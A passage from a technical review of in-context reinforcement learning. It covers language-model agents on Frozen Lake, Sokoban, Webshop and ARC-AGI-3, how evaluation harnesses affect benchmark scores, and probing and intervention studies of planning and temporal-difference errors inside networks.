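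As a simplified example, suppose an agent moves from state A to B without reward, then from B to C with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, let κ be 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, and let all estimates start at 0. The first layer computes an error of 1 for the step out of B and sets V(B) to 1. The second layer computes an error of 0.9 for the step out of A and sets V(A) to 0.9. Moving the reward in the context to the first step changes the values without changing the weights, so the evaluation is retargetable. In this example, the reward's effect reaches back one more step with each layer, which limits how far ahead a shallow network can evaluate.

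The same weights can serve two tasks if the kernel can represent both value functions, meaning that both lie in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains the functions built by combining copies of the kernel centred on different states, together with their limits. The tasks need not share objects, goals or an environment name. The condition can fail if one task needs a sharper kernel than the other, because fixed weights fix δ, which sets the kernel's sharpness.

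He and colleagues tested the idea on Meta-World tasks, including Pick-Place, Shelf-Place, Plate-Slide and Button-Press, and report that the errors converged with one fixed set of weights. They also applied models trained on one task to others, and relate success or failure to whether the kernel's parameters match. Abrupt jumps in a task's values also caused failures.

They call each task a domain and describe the result as cross-domain generalisation. By the definitions used here, these domains are not separate environment families. Polubarov and colleagues list the same format for every Meta-World task, with 39 numbers in each observation and four in each action. Switching from Plate-Slide to Button-Press changes the objects and the reward, but not the size or meaning of the network's inputs. The proof also relies on a fixed format, because the size of its weight matrices depends on the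 number of values in a state.

He and colleagues present their work as a first step towards explaining results such as those of Kirsch and colleagues, whose agent trained on a simulated ant and made some progress with other bodies. The theorem does not cover handling new formats or choosing actions, both of which that agent also had to do. Policy evaluation alone would also not be enough to redirect an agent to an arbitrary goal, because the values it estimates depend on the agent's current policy, as successor features do.

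## Language-model agents in unfamiliar interactive environments

A language model reads and writes text, so it can attempt any environment that someone can describe in words, symbols or code. The same model can cross a grid, search an online shop or type commands into a computer terminal without new parts, whereas Vintix II could not attempt a task whose sensors matched none of its encoders.

### One format for many environments

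In the game Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Two studies turned it into text in opposite ways. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, gave the model only the number of the tile it stood on and let it answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", words they chose because the model already understood them. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, showed the model the whole map but called the four actions "Direction 1" to "Direction 4" and randomly assigned these names to the real directions in each new environment.

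The first version hides the goal and the holes, while the second hides the dynamics. They resemble Lee and colleagues' two Dark Room experiments, except that the model's training data probably included descriptions of Frozen Lake. The game is a standard exercise for students of reinforcement learning, and other games in these studies, such as Sokoban and Minesweeper, are decades old.

This makes it hard to say which environment families are new to a language model. Whether a family is new depends on what the model's training varied, and researchers usually know this only for the reinforcement learning they did themselves, not for the text used in pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's older puzzles, which present coloured grids as arrays of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt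 did not identify the puzzles or include the colour for each number. Its training data had evidently included such puzzles.

One remedy is to randomize part of each environment and hide it from the agent. A model may have read that Frozen Lake has holes, but it can't know in advance that Direction 3 means "down" in a newly generated environment. Chen and colleagues also built Alchemy-Random, in which the agent combines elements to make a target element. The elements have nonsense names such as "hjklt", and each environment has its own recipes, so knowledge of real chemistry doesn't help.

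### First attempts and later attempts

First-attempt performance on a task should reflect skill stored in the weights, and improvement on later attempts should reflect learning from experience. Both measures are imperfect, because a model can learn during its first attempt, and more attempts give it more chances to succeed by luck. An agent that learns nothing and has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time.

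Rentschler and Roberts used Q-learning to train a small set of weights added to the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model learned to estimate the value of each action from the full history of states, actions and rewards so far. The target for each estimate was the reward just received plus 0.9 times the highest estimated value of any action at the next step. The training data came from 250 Frozen Lake maps. Each training sequence stayed on one map for 20 to 40 episodes and then switched to another.

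With the weights frozen, the researchers tested the model on 50 new maps, each three to five tiles wide and high. It reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes, and they report an improvement of roughly 900%. However, they replaced the model's choices with random moves during the first 20 episodes, starting with all of them and ending with none. The improvement is therefore relative to mostly random behaviour, so it is not a fair measure of learning. The late successes are still informative, because the model could not see the map and had to learn where the goal was from its record.

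The model needed the random moves to keep it from settling into poor routes. Even with them, it usually failed because it had not explored the whole map. It nearly always avoided holes but often walked the same loop until its time ran out. The experimenters supplied much of the exploration, so this is not a full cold start.

Rentschler and Roberts also tested the model on larger maps, six to seven tiles on a side, where it improved, but by less. In another test, they changed the map after 30 episodes without telling the model. Its success rate fell, then recovered almost to its previous level. The model had been trained on sequences that also switched maps.

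Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the model to explore for itself. Their method, LaMer, applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and this goes into its context for the next attempt. Leaving out discounting within an attempt, an action in the first attempt earns credit

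G = g₁ + 0.6 · g₂ + 0.36 · g₃

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn credit.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method tested, which trains each attempt separately. Both methods had the same number of training attempts. Webshop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a request. The figures are percentages of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

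| Environment | Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer was worse on the first attempt but much better by the third, so its advantage did not come from stronger first attempts. Before training, the model solved at most 12.9% of tasks within three attempts in any of the three environments, so most of LaMer's first-attempt skill also came from reinforcement learning.

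Some of the improvement over later attempts may come from variety rather than learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour more repetitive, so a second attempt often repeated the first. LaMer kept more variety, and different guesses succeed more often than repeated ones. When Jiang and colleagues varied what the model kept between attempts, it solved 69.5% of Minesweeper tasks with only the records of earlier attempts, 80.5% with only its reflections, and 74.4% with both. What the model kept affected its success, but all three versions kept some memory, so the comparison doesn't show how well varied guesses would do by themselves.

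The games also differ in what an agent can learn from a failed attempt. In Minesweeper, a failure can reveal where a mine is. In Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the whole board is visible from the start, so the gains must come mainly from correcting a bad plan or trying another one.

### Carrying knowledge to a different task

A model that retries one task may only repair its last solution. Chen and colleagues instead gave the model new tasks in the same environment. In FrozenLake-Obscure, each task has a new map, but the hidden meanings of the four directions stay the same. After each task, the model writes a short hint to use on later tasks, and a good hint lists what the four directions mean.

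They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on sequences of four tasks. Each attempt at a task earned the average reward of that task and all later ones in the sequence, and so did each hint, apart from a small reward for its format. The first row below gives the mean reward, which equals the success rate, at the start of training.

| | First task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.18 | 0.28 |
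| End of training | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The first column mostly reflects skill in the weights, although a model can work out some of the directions during its first task. Scores in this column can't get very high, because a model that doesn't know the directions can fail before it learns them. If three holes surround the starting square, for example, it falls into one on its first step 75% of the time. The gain from the first task to the fourth rose from 0.10 to 0.31, so training also taught the model to use its earlier experience.

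This is a within-family result. The 50,000 training instances almost certainly covered all 24 possible orderings of the four actions, so the model only had to find out which one applied. Chen and colleagues obtained similar results on larger maps and longer sequences.

They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three harder environments. One of them, GridNavigation, comes close to a test of planning that earlier agents lacked. The agent crosses a grid where each cell has a hidden cost, and it learns the costs near its path. The next task uses the same grid with a new start and destination. A planner could combine the costs it has learned to find a route it has never taken.

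Before training, the model did worse on later tasks than on the first, apparently because the partial map and its own hints confused it. A model therefore cannot always use helpful information in its context. After training, the model did better on later tasks than on the first. This improvement is consistent with planning, but the model had practised on this kind of grid. It had to learn the costs from experience, but the prompt stated each destination, so it did not have to infer its goal from rewards.

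### Transfer to environments left out of training

Chen and colleagues tested the model they had trained only on FrozenLake-Obscure in two other environments, Alchemy-Random and TerminalSimulator, and it improved in both. In TerminalSimulator, the agent copies, moves and unpacks files by typing commands. This looks nothing like FrozenLake's grid of ice, so it is a larger change than most agents in earlier sections could handle.

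However, they urge caution about TerminalSimulator. When the model worked through a sequence of different tasks, it did no better on later tasks than on early ones. The tasks were largely unrelated, so a hint from one seldom helped with the next. The model did improve when it repeated a single task. They suggest that training may also have made the model better at using feedback within an attempt, but they have not established what caused the higher scores, which could partly reflect more general habits, such as following the required answer format.

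Jiang and colleagues tested a smaller jump in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore and held out two: cooling an object and putting it away, and finding and placing two objects. The untrained model succeeded at 42.8% of the cooling tasks, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at 58.1%, and LaMer at 81.0%. On the two-object tasks, the success rates were 21.2%, 36.0% and 50.2%. Training had included heating an object and putting it away, so the cooling task required little that was new. Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to harder versions of the same environment and to fairly similar environments.

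Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that transfer can also be negative. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four text environments (Webshop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory) and tested it on the other three. In their early experiments, scores in the other environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

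The choice of training environment made a large difference. Sokoban, with its simple grid, prepared the model for SciWorld better than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's tasks look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Sokoban's information-rich observations and its need for long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of richer observations directly. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the observations during training consistently improved performance in the other environments. Asking the model to reason step by step also preserved its performance there.

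They measured success on a single attempt, so their results measure skill stored in the weights, not learning over repeated attempts. The test environments were also not entirely new to the model. The original model almost never succeeded in Webshop or SciWorld, so before the main training they gave it some practice on Webshop and, for a second version, demonstrations from the test environments.

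Jiang and colleagues' comparison on two kinds of chore in ALFWorld supports the view that training a model to learn transfers better than training it to solve tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning also improved on the untrained model there, but it hurt performance in Liu and colleagues' experiments. How much the environments differ therefore probably matters as well as the training method.

### Whether the rewards redirect the model

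None of the main experiments above reverses or shuffles the rewards in a language model's context, so none is a counterpart to Kirsch's test with hearts and traps.

In several of these experiments, such a control would reveal little, because the rewards give the model almost no new information. FrozenLake-Obscure marks the goal on the map, and the model can learn the directions by watching where it moves. In LaMer, a trial ends when the model succeeds, so a model on its second attempt already knows that the first one failed. In PDE-Discovery, another of Chen and colleagues' environments, the agent tries to find the equation that governs a physical system. It never sees its reward, because computing one requires knowing the right answer. The trained model still improved over successive tasks, so the improvement must have come from the data it collected.

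Rentschler and Roberts provide the best evidence that a language model uses rewards. They filled the context with two recorded paths that crossed. One ended in a hole and the other at the goal. The agent had to start on one path and switch to the other, which it did in all five trials. Because the model was not given the map, only the reward distinguished the goal from the hole. Moving only the reward to the end of the other path would show whether the model was simply biased toward one part of the grid.

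Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why some models ignore their context. They analyse a simple learner that chooses between two actions in two situations. In the first situation, action 1 pays 0.6 and action 2 pays 0.4. In the second, the payoffs are reversed. The learner can always tell which situation it is in. If the first situation occurs with probability ρ, then always choosing action 1 earns on average

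0.6 · ρ + 0.4 · (1 − ρ) = 0.4 + 0.2 · ρ

and choosing correctly each time earns 0.6. When ρ is 0.8, the fixed habit earns 0.56, so attention to the situation is worth only another 0.04.

Training first pushes such a learner towards the habit. With unlimited training it eventually learns to use the context, but the habit can last a very long time. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, learners trained with ρ at 0.7 or higher strongly favoured action 1 in both situations and never stopped doing so. With ρ at 0.5, the learner chose the correct action in each situation. A language model is far more complicated, but the analysis fits Kirsch's ordinary agent, which kept collecting hearts after they stopped earning reward.

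### Games without stated rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small games, 110 of which the Foundation keeps private. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and accepts a few keys, clicks on cells, or both. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but does not include the rules or explain what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

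After each action, the model receives the new grid as text and the number of its current level. It never sees a score (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026), and the only thing resembling a reward is reaching the next level.

An agent in Dark Room has learned in training that one square gives a reward, so it only has to find that square. A player of ARC-AGI-3 must first work out what might count as winning. The opening level is deliberately easy, and even random play sometimes completes it, so it can give the player one example of a win. The player must then apply that example to later levels, which keep adding rules. In an early set of six games, each new level introduced new mechanics, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

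To succeed at ARC-AGI-3, an agent must explore, learn how the game works, guess the goal correctly, and plan. The benchmark is therefore a broad test of learning in new environments but a poor way to isolate retargeting.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. A model's score for each level is roughly

score = (h / a)²

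where h is a typical successful player's number of actions and a is the model's. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person would score 1%, although the Foundation stops a run after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total, so a model that matched people on every first level and then got stuck would score about 6.7%.

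The best score at the March 2026 release was far below that. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the Foundation's revised figures from April put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

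### What the harness adds

A harness is the software that passes a game's observations to a model and the model's actions back to the game. It also controls how much of the interaction history the model receives. In-context learning depends entirely on that history, so a harness can improve or ruin learning without changing the model's weights.

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, a technique called compaction. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates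 that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets every model carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. Astra's scores on the semi-private games depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
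|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% is fairer.

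Neither of Astra's harnesses contained strategies for the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. *ARC-AGI-3* shows why such harnesses mislead. A hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness supplied an approach that suited the first game, but the model could not find one for the second.

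The adapter's result is arguably more relevant to in-context learning. Nobody would test an RL² agent by erasing part of its hidden state after every step, and the Standard harness does something similar, so the model must also recognise what will matter later and write it down.

### Learning a game or recognising it

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's gains, but The Decoder considers training on similar puzzles a plausible cause.

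Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, support this suspicion. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on the genre, but Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on.

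Astra's behaviour gives some evidence of model-building. It kept notes, in a compact notation of its own, on where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take in what order. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Such efficiency rules out blind trial and error, but it could come from quick inference, good prior guesses about how such games work, or both.

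In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. The route-finder comes close to Wentworth's definition of retargetable search, because it can accept a new destination without being rewritten. But the search runs in the code, so the test doesn't show that the network performs a similar search internally, or whether Astra would notice if the goal changed in a game it had already mastered.

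## What has been found inside reward-adapting networks

Behaviour alone seldom reveals how an in-context reinforcement learner works. Search, stored successor features and a recalled policy all lead to the same choices at the fork with the red and blue exits. Harder tests rule out some mechanisms, but a network that passes them may still use one that nobody thought to test for. Some researchers have therefore examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

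### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity, such as the distance to the goal, from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations in many situations and fit the probe to some of them. A linear probe that sorts situations into classes gives each class k the score

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k holds the weights fitted for that class. If the class with the highest score is usually right in new situations too, the activations contain information about the quantity.

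However, the network may not use that information. Suppose a Dark Room agent has found the rewarded square and mostly stays there. A probe for the goal's location could succeed by reading the agent's position, even if the network keeps no separate record of the goal. The probe itself can also compute the quantity, so a good control is to fit a second probe to the network's raw inputs.

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if overwriting the suspected record of the goal sends the agent to a different square, the record controls where the agent goes. A probe cannot support this causal claim because it does not separate the record from whatever varies with it.

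Interventions also need controls, because almost any damage can make an agent perform worse. Researchers should compare each intervention with a similar change to unrelated activations. An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Beliefs in a recurrent network's memory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the Bayesian account of meta-training describes both a network's behaviour and its memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a biased coin, and on four two-armed bandits. These tasks are simple enough that we can calculate what an ideal agent would do and remember. For a bandit whose arms either pay out or don't, the ideal agent only has to remember the number of successes and failures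 on each arm.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues gave a trained network and an ideal agent the same history and trained a small network to convert one's memory state into the other's. They then checked what output the converted state produced.

Converting the trained network's memory into the ideal agent's counts works like a probe. The ideal agent produced nearly the same outputs from the converted states as the network had from its own. The reverse conversion is an intervention, because it writes the ideal agent's counts into the network's memory. It was less reliable, and on some tasks the network's outputs differed noticeably from the ideal agent's.

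Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. The ideal agent uses only the counts, but a network may reach different states after two sequences with the same counts, and no translator can recover both states from one set of counts. The procedure may also have added errors, since it wrote only the few main components of the memory and set the rest to their averages.

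For the bandits, the translator often matched the memory states of untrained networks about as well as those of trained ones. In a large random network, each history tends to produce a different memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. A successful probe of this kind is therefore weak evidence of what training has produced.

These results are good evidence of task inference but not of search. The ideal agent in this study used Gittins indices calculated in advance, which account for how one pull can inform later ones, so it could choose arms optimally without looking ahead during the task. A network could likewise store a function from counts to choices. The results fit stored values best, though recalled policies remain possible.

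### How a transformer uses its stored experience

Mazes are a better test of planning than bandits because the agent has to find a route. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan trained three-layer Decision-Pretrained Transformers on an open 5 × 5 grid and on a branching maze with up to 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch. In each task, new random numbers represented the places, so the network had to work out the layout from a recorded, mostly random walk.

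The transformer holds each recorded step as a token, a list of numbers that it updates from layer to layer. A final token represents the agent's current location and produces the action.

In the grid, the network performed almost perfectly once its context included a single visit to the reward. Given a record of a roundabout path, it took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. These shortcuts look like the result of planning with a map of the grid.

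Fang and Rajan first looked for stored values. The value of a place is γᵈ if the reward is d moves away. A linear probe could predict this value in the grid, but it did better when d was the straight-line distance. A square three columns and three rows from the reward is six moves away, since the agent can't move diagonally, but only about 4.2 squares away in a straight line. The network therefore seems to represent the grid's geometry and not the values that a standard algorithm would learn. In the maze, the probe worked only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide the agent from elsewhere.

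They then tested for planning by blocking the final token's access to selected memories. A planner that traces its route when it acts would need the memories of places along the way. In both environments, blocking memories from the middle of the route did not affect the network's choices. In the grid, blocking memories near the agent or the goal made its choices worse, but only when the blocking was in the second layer.

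For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the network works out coordinates, calculates the direction to the goal, and moves that way. Both the agent's position and the direction could be read from the second layer. This strategy is a simple form of goal-conditioned competence, and it explains the shortcuts without assuming any search. It would probably fail if a wall blocked the direct route.

The maze network uses a different strategy. Only six places, those on the path from the entrance to the reward, require a choice between left and right. From nearly everywhere else, the agent should go back towards the entrance, which the network does by default. The network also appears to mark the memories that lie on the path to the reward. When Fang and Rajan let the last layer use only the marked memories of the current place, its choices stayed the same, but they got worse when it could use only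 the unmarked ones.

Fang and Rajan conclude that neither network uses value learning or path planning in the standard sense. However, their tests for planning cover only the computations at the final token, so they do not rule out planning in how the maze network produces its marks. Fang and Rajan suggest that it links recorded steps backwards from the reward. If so, it does a kind of backward search in advance and stores the result in its memories. Their evidence is that probes detect the marks at the two ends of the path in earlier layers than those in the middle. The maze results are therefore compatible with search, while the grid results count against it.

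Storing results this way could make switching goals harder. In this type of transformer, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a later reward can't change the marks on older memories. If the reward moved, the network would have to mark newer memories and give them priority. Fang and Rajan kept the reward in one place throughout each task, so their results don't show whether the network can do this.

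### Temporal-difference errors

He and colleagues' kernel account relied on temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later one. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. In Q-learning, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The algorithm then corrects its estimate:

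Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

where α is the learning rate. For example, going left might earn nothing but lead to a state whose best action is worth 9 points. If the old estimate for going left is 4 and γ is 0.99, the error is 0 + 8.91 − 4 = 4.91. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to about 4.49.

**A transformer that runs the algorithm.** Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can perform such updates during its forward pass, a single run from input to output. Like He and colleagues' transformer, theirs evaluates a fixed policy, so its errors use the policy's next state and no maximum. Each column of the input describes one recorded step by the state's features φⱼ, the next state's features and the reward. The last column contains the state to evaluate. With suitable weights,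 each layer performs the update

u_new = u + (α/n) · Σⱼ (rⱼ + γ u · φⱼ₊₁ − u · φⱼ) φⱼ

where n is the number of steps and u · φ is the estimated value of a state with features φ. The vector u starts at zero and depends only on the context, so the same network can evaluate a new task.

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. The last entry in each column starts as the reward, and each layer changes it to the error under the latest estimate. As in the maze network, the memory of a step comes to hold a computed result as well as the original experience.

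To find out whether training would produce such weights, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states. They trained the transformers only to estimate values accurately, without specifying an algorithm. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the ones in the proof. But when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same state features, the algorithm did not emerge. OmniRL showed a similar dependence on varied training.

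This finding suggests that the network uses values rather than search or recalled policies, but it computes those values from its context rather than storing them in its weights. As with He and colleagues' result, policy evaluation alone would not be enough to redirect an agent.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal difference errors in Llama 3 70B, which was trained to predict text and had no meta-training on reward tasks. In their two-step game, the model first chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earned no points, and then chose again for points. After seven episodes of random choices, the model did much better than chance and often found the best policy. Q-learning predicted its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards.

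The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a long list of activations as a combination of a few active features. In the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with Q-learning's temporal-difference error, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the error.

Setting this feature to zero significantly reduced the model's score and made its choices less like Q-learning's. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same block did not make its choices less like Q-learning's. This is causal evidence that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature represents exactly this error.

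Demircan and colleagues give a more precise effect size for a task without rewards, in which the model had to predict the next item in a random walk through 15 connected items. The best possible accuracy was 25%, and zeroing one error-like feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The error was in predictions of future visits to each item, which are closely related to successor features. This error's correlation with the model's features reached 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a surprise signal from an algorithm that only counts transitions.

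In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when given the true rewards than when given random ones. The other language-model studies lacked this control. Zeroing four error-like features made its predictions worse, while zeroing unrelated features had little effect.

Flipping the signs of the rewards did less harm than removing them, which is surprising if the model assumed that the agents were seeking high rewards. The model could have used the flipped reward as a landmark, since it still distinguishes the goal from other squares.

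These results favour value learning, but they don't rule out search. For the two-step game, Demircan and colleagues did not compare the model's choices with those of a planner, which would also have considered both steps. In the grid, Q-learning agents produced the moves, so features that track Q-learning's errors might help predict those moves whatever method Llama uses for its own choices.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

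The most direct evidence of search comes from a network that was trained only on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and was not trained to adapt to new rewards. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines this recurrent network, which performs three rounds of internal computation before each move. The walls and targets were visible and changed between levels, but the aim was always to push four boxes onto four targets.

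The network's memory has the same layout as the 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues probed this memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Their probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they present, the routes grew from both ends and changed when they proved blocked.

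When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was searching. During training, the routes became readable at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels after such pauses.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans in levels designed with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To get the agent to take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They did this on 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

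| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, so an arbitrary disturbance was sometimes enough to send the agent the long way. The probe vectors worked much more consistently.

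This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but not that the search is retargetable. The edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, which was still to put every box on a target. If training has tuned the search to that goal, as Shah's argument predicts, the network might plan badly for a different one, such as lining the boxes up against a wall.

The contrast with Fang and Rajan's grid network may come from the tasks. In Sokoban, a careless push can make a level unsolvable, while in an open grid an agent only needs to know the goal's direction. The Sokoban network also differs in having extra rounds of computation and a memory laid out like the board. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so planning probably doesn't require recurrence.

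### Editing an inferred goal

None of these studies gives an in-context reinforcement learner a new goal by editing its activations. Mikulik and colleagues came closest when they wrote counts into a bandit network's memory, because the counts determine which arm it should prefer. But the network had already learned to choose either arm during training.

The maze network would allow a more informative test. Researchers could move the marks to memories along another branch without changing the recorded rewards. If the agent followed that branch, this would show that the marks control its destination, but not that the network can find the route itself, since the researchers would have supplied it. To test that, they could change only the early activations that indicate where the reward is, then check whether later layers mark the path to the new location. Training placed rewards only at the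 ends of branches, so a reward at a junction would test whether the network could find a route to a new kind of goal.
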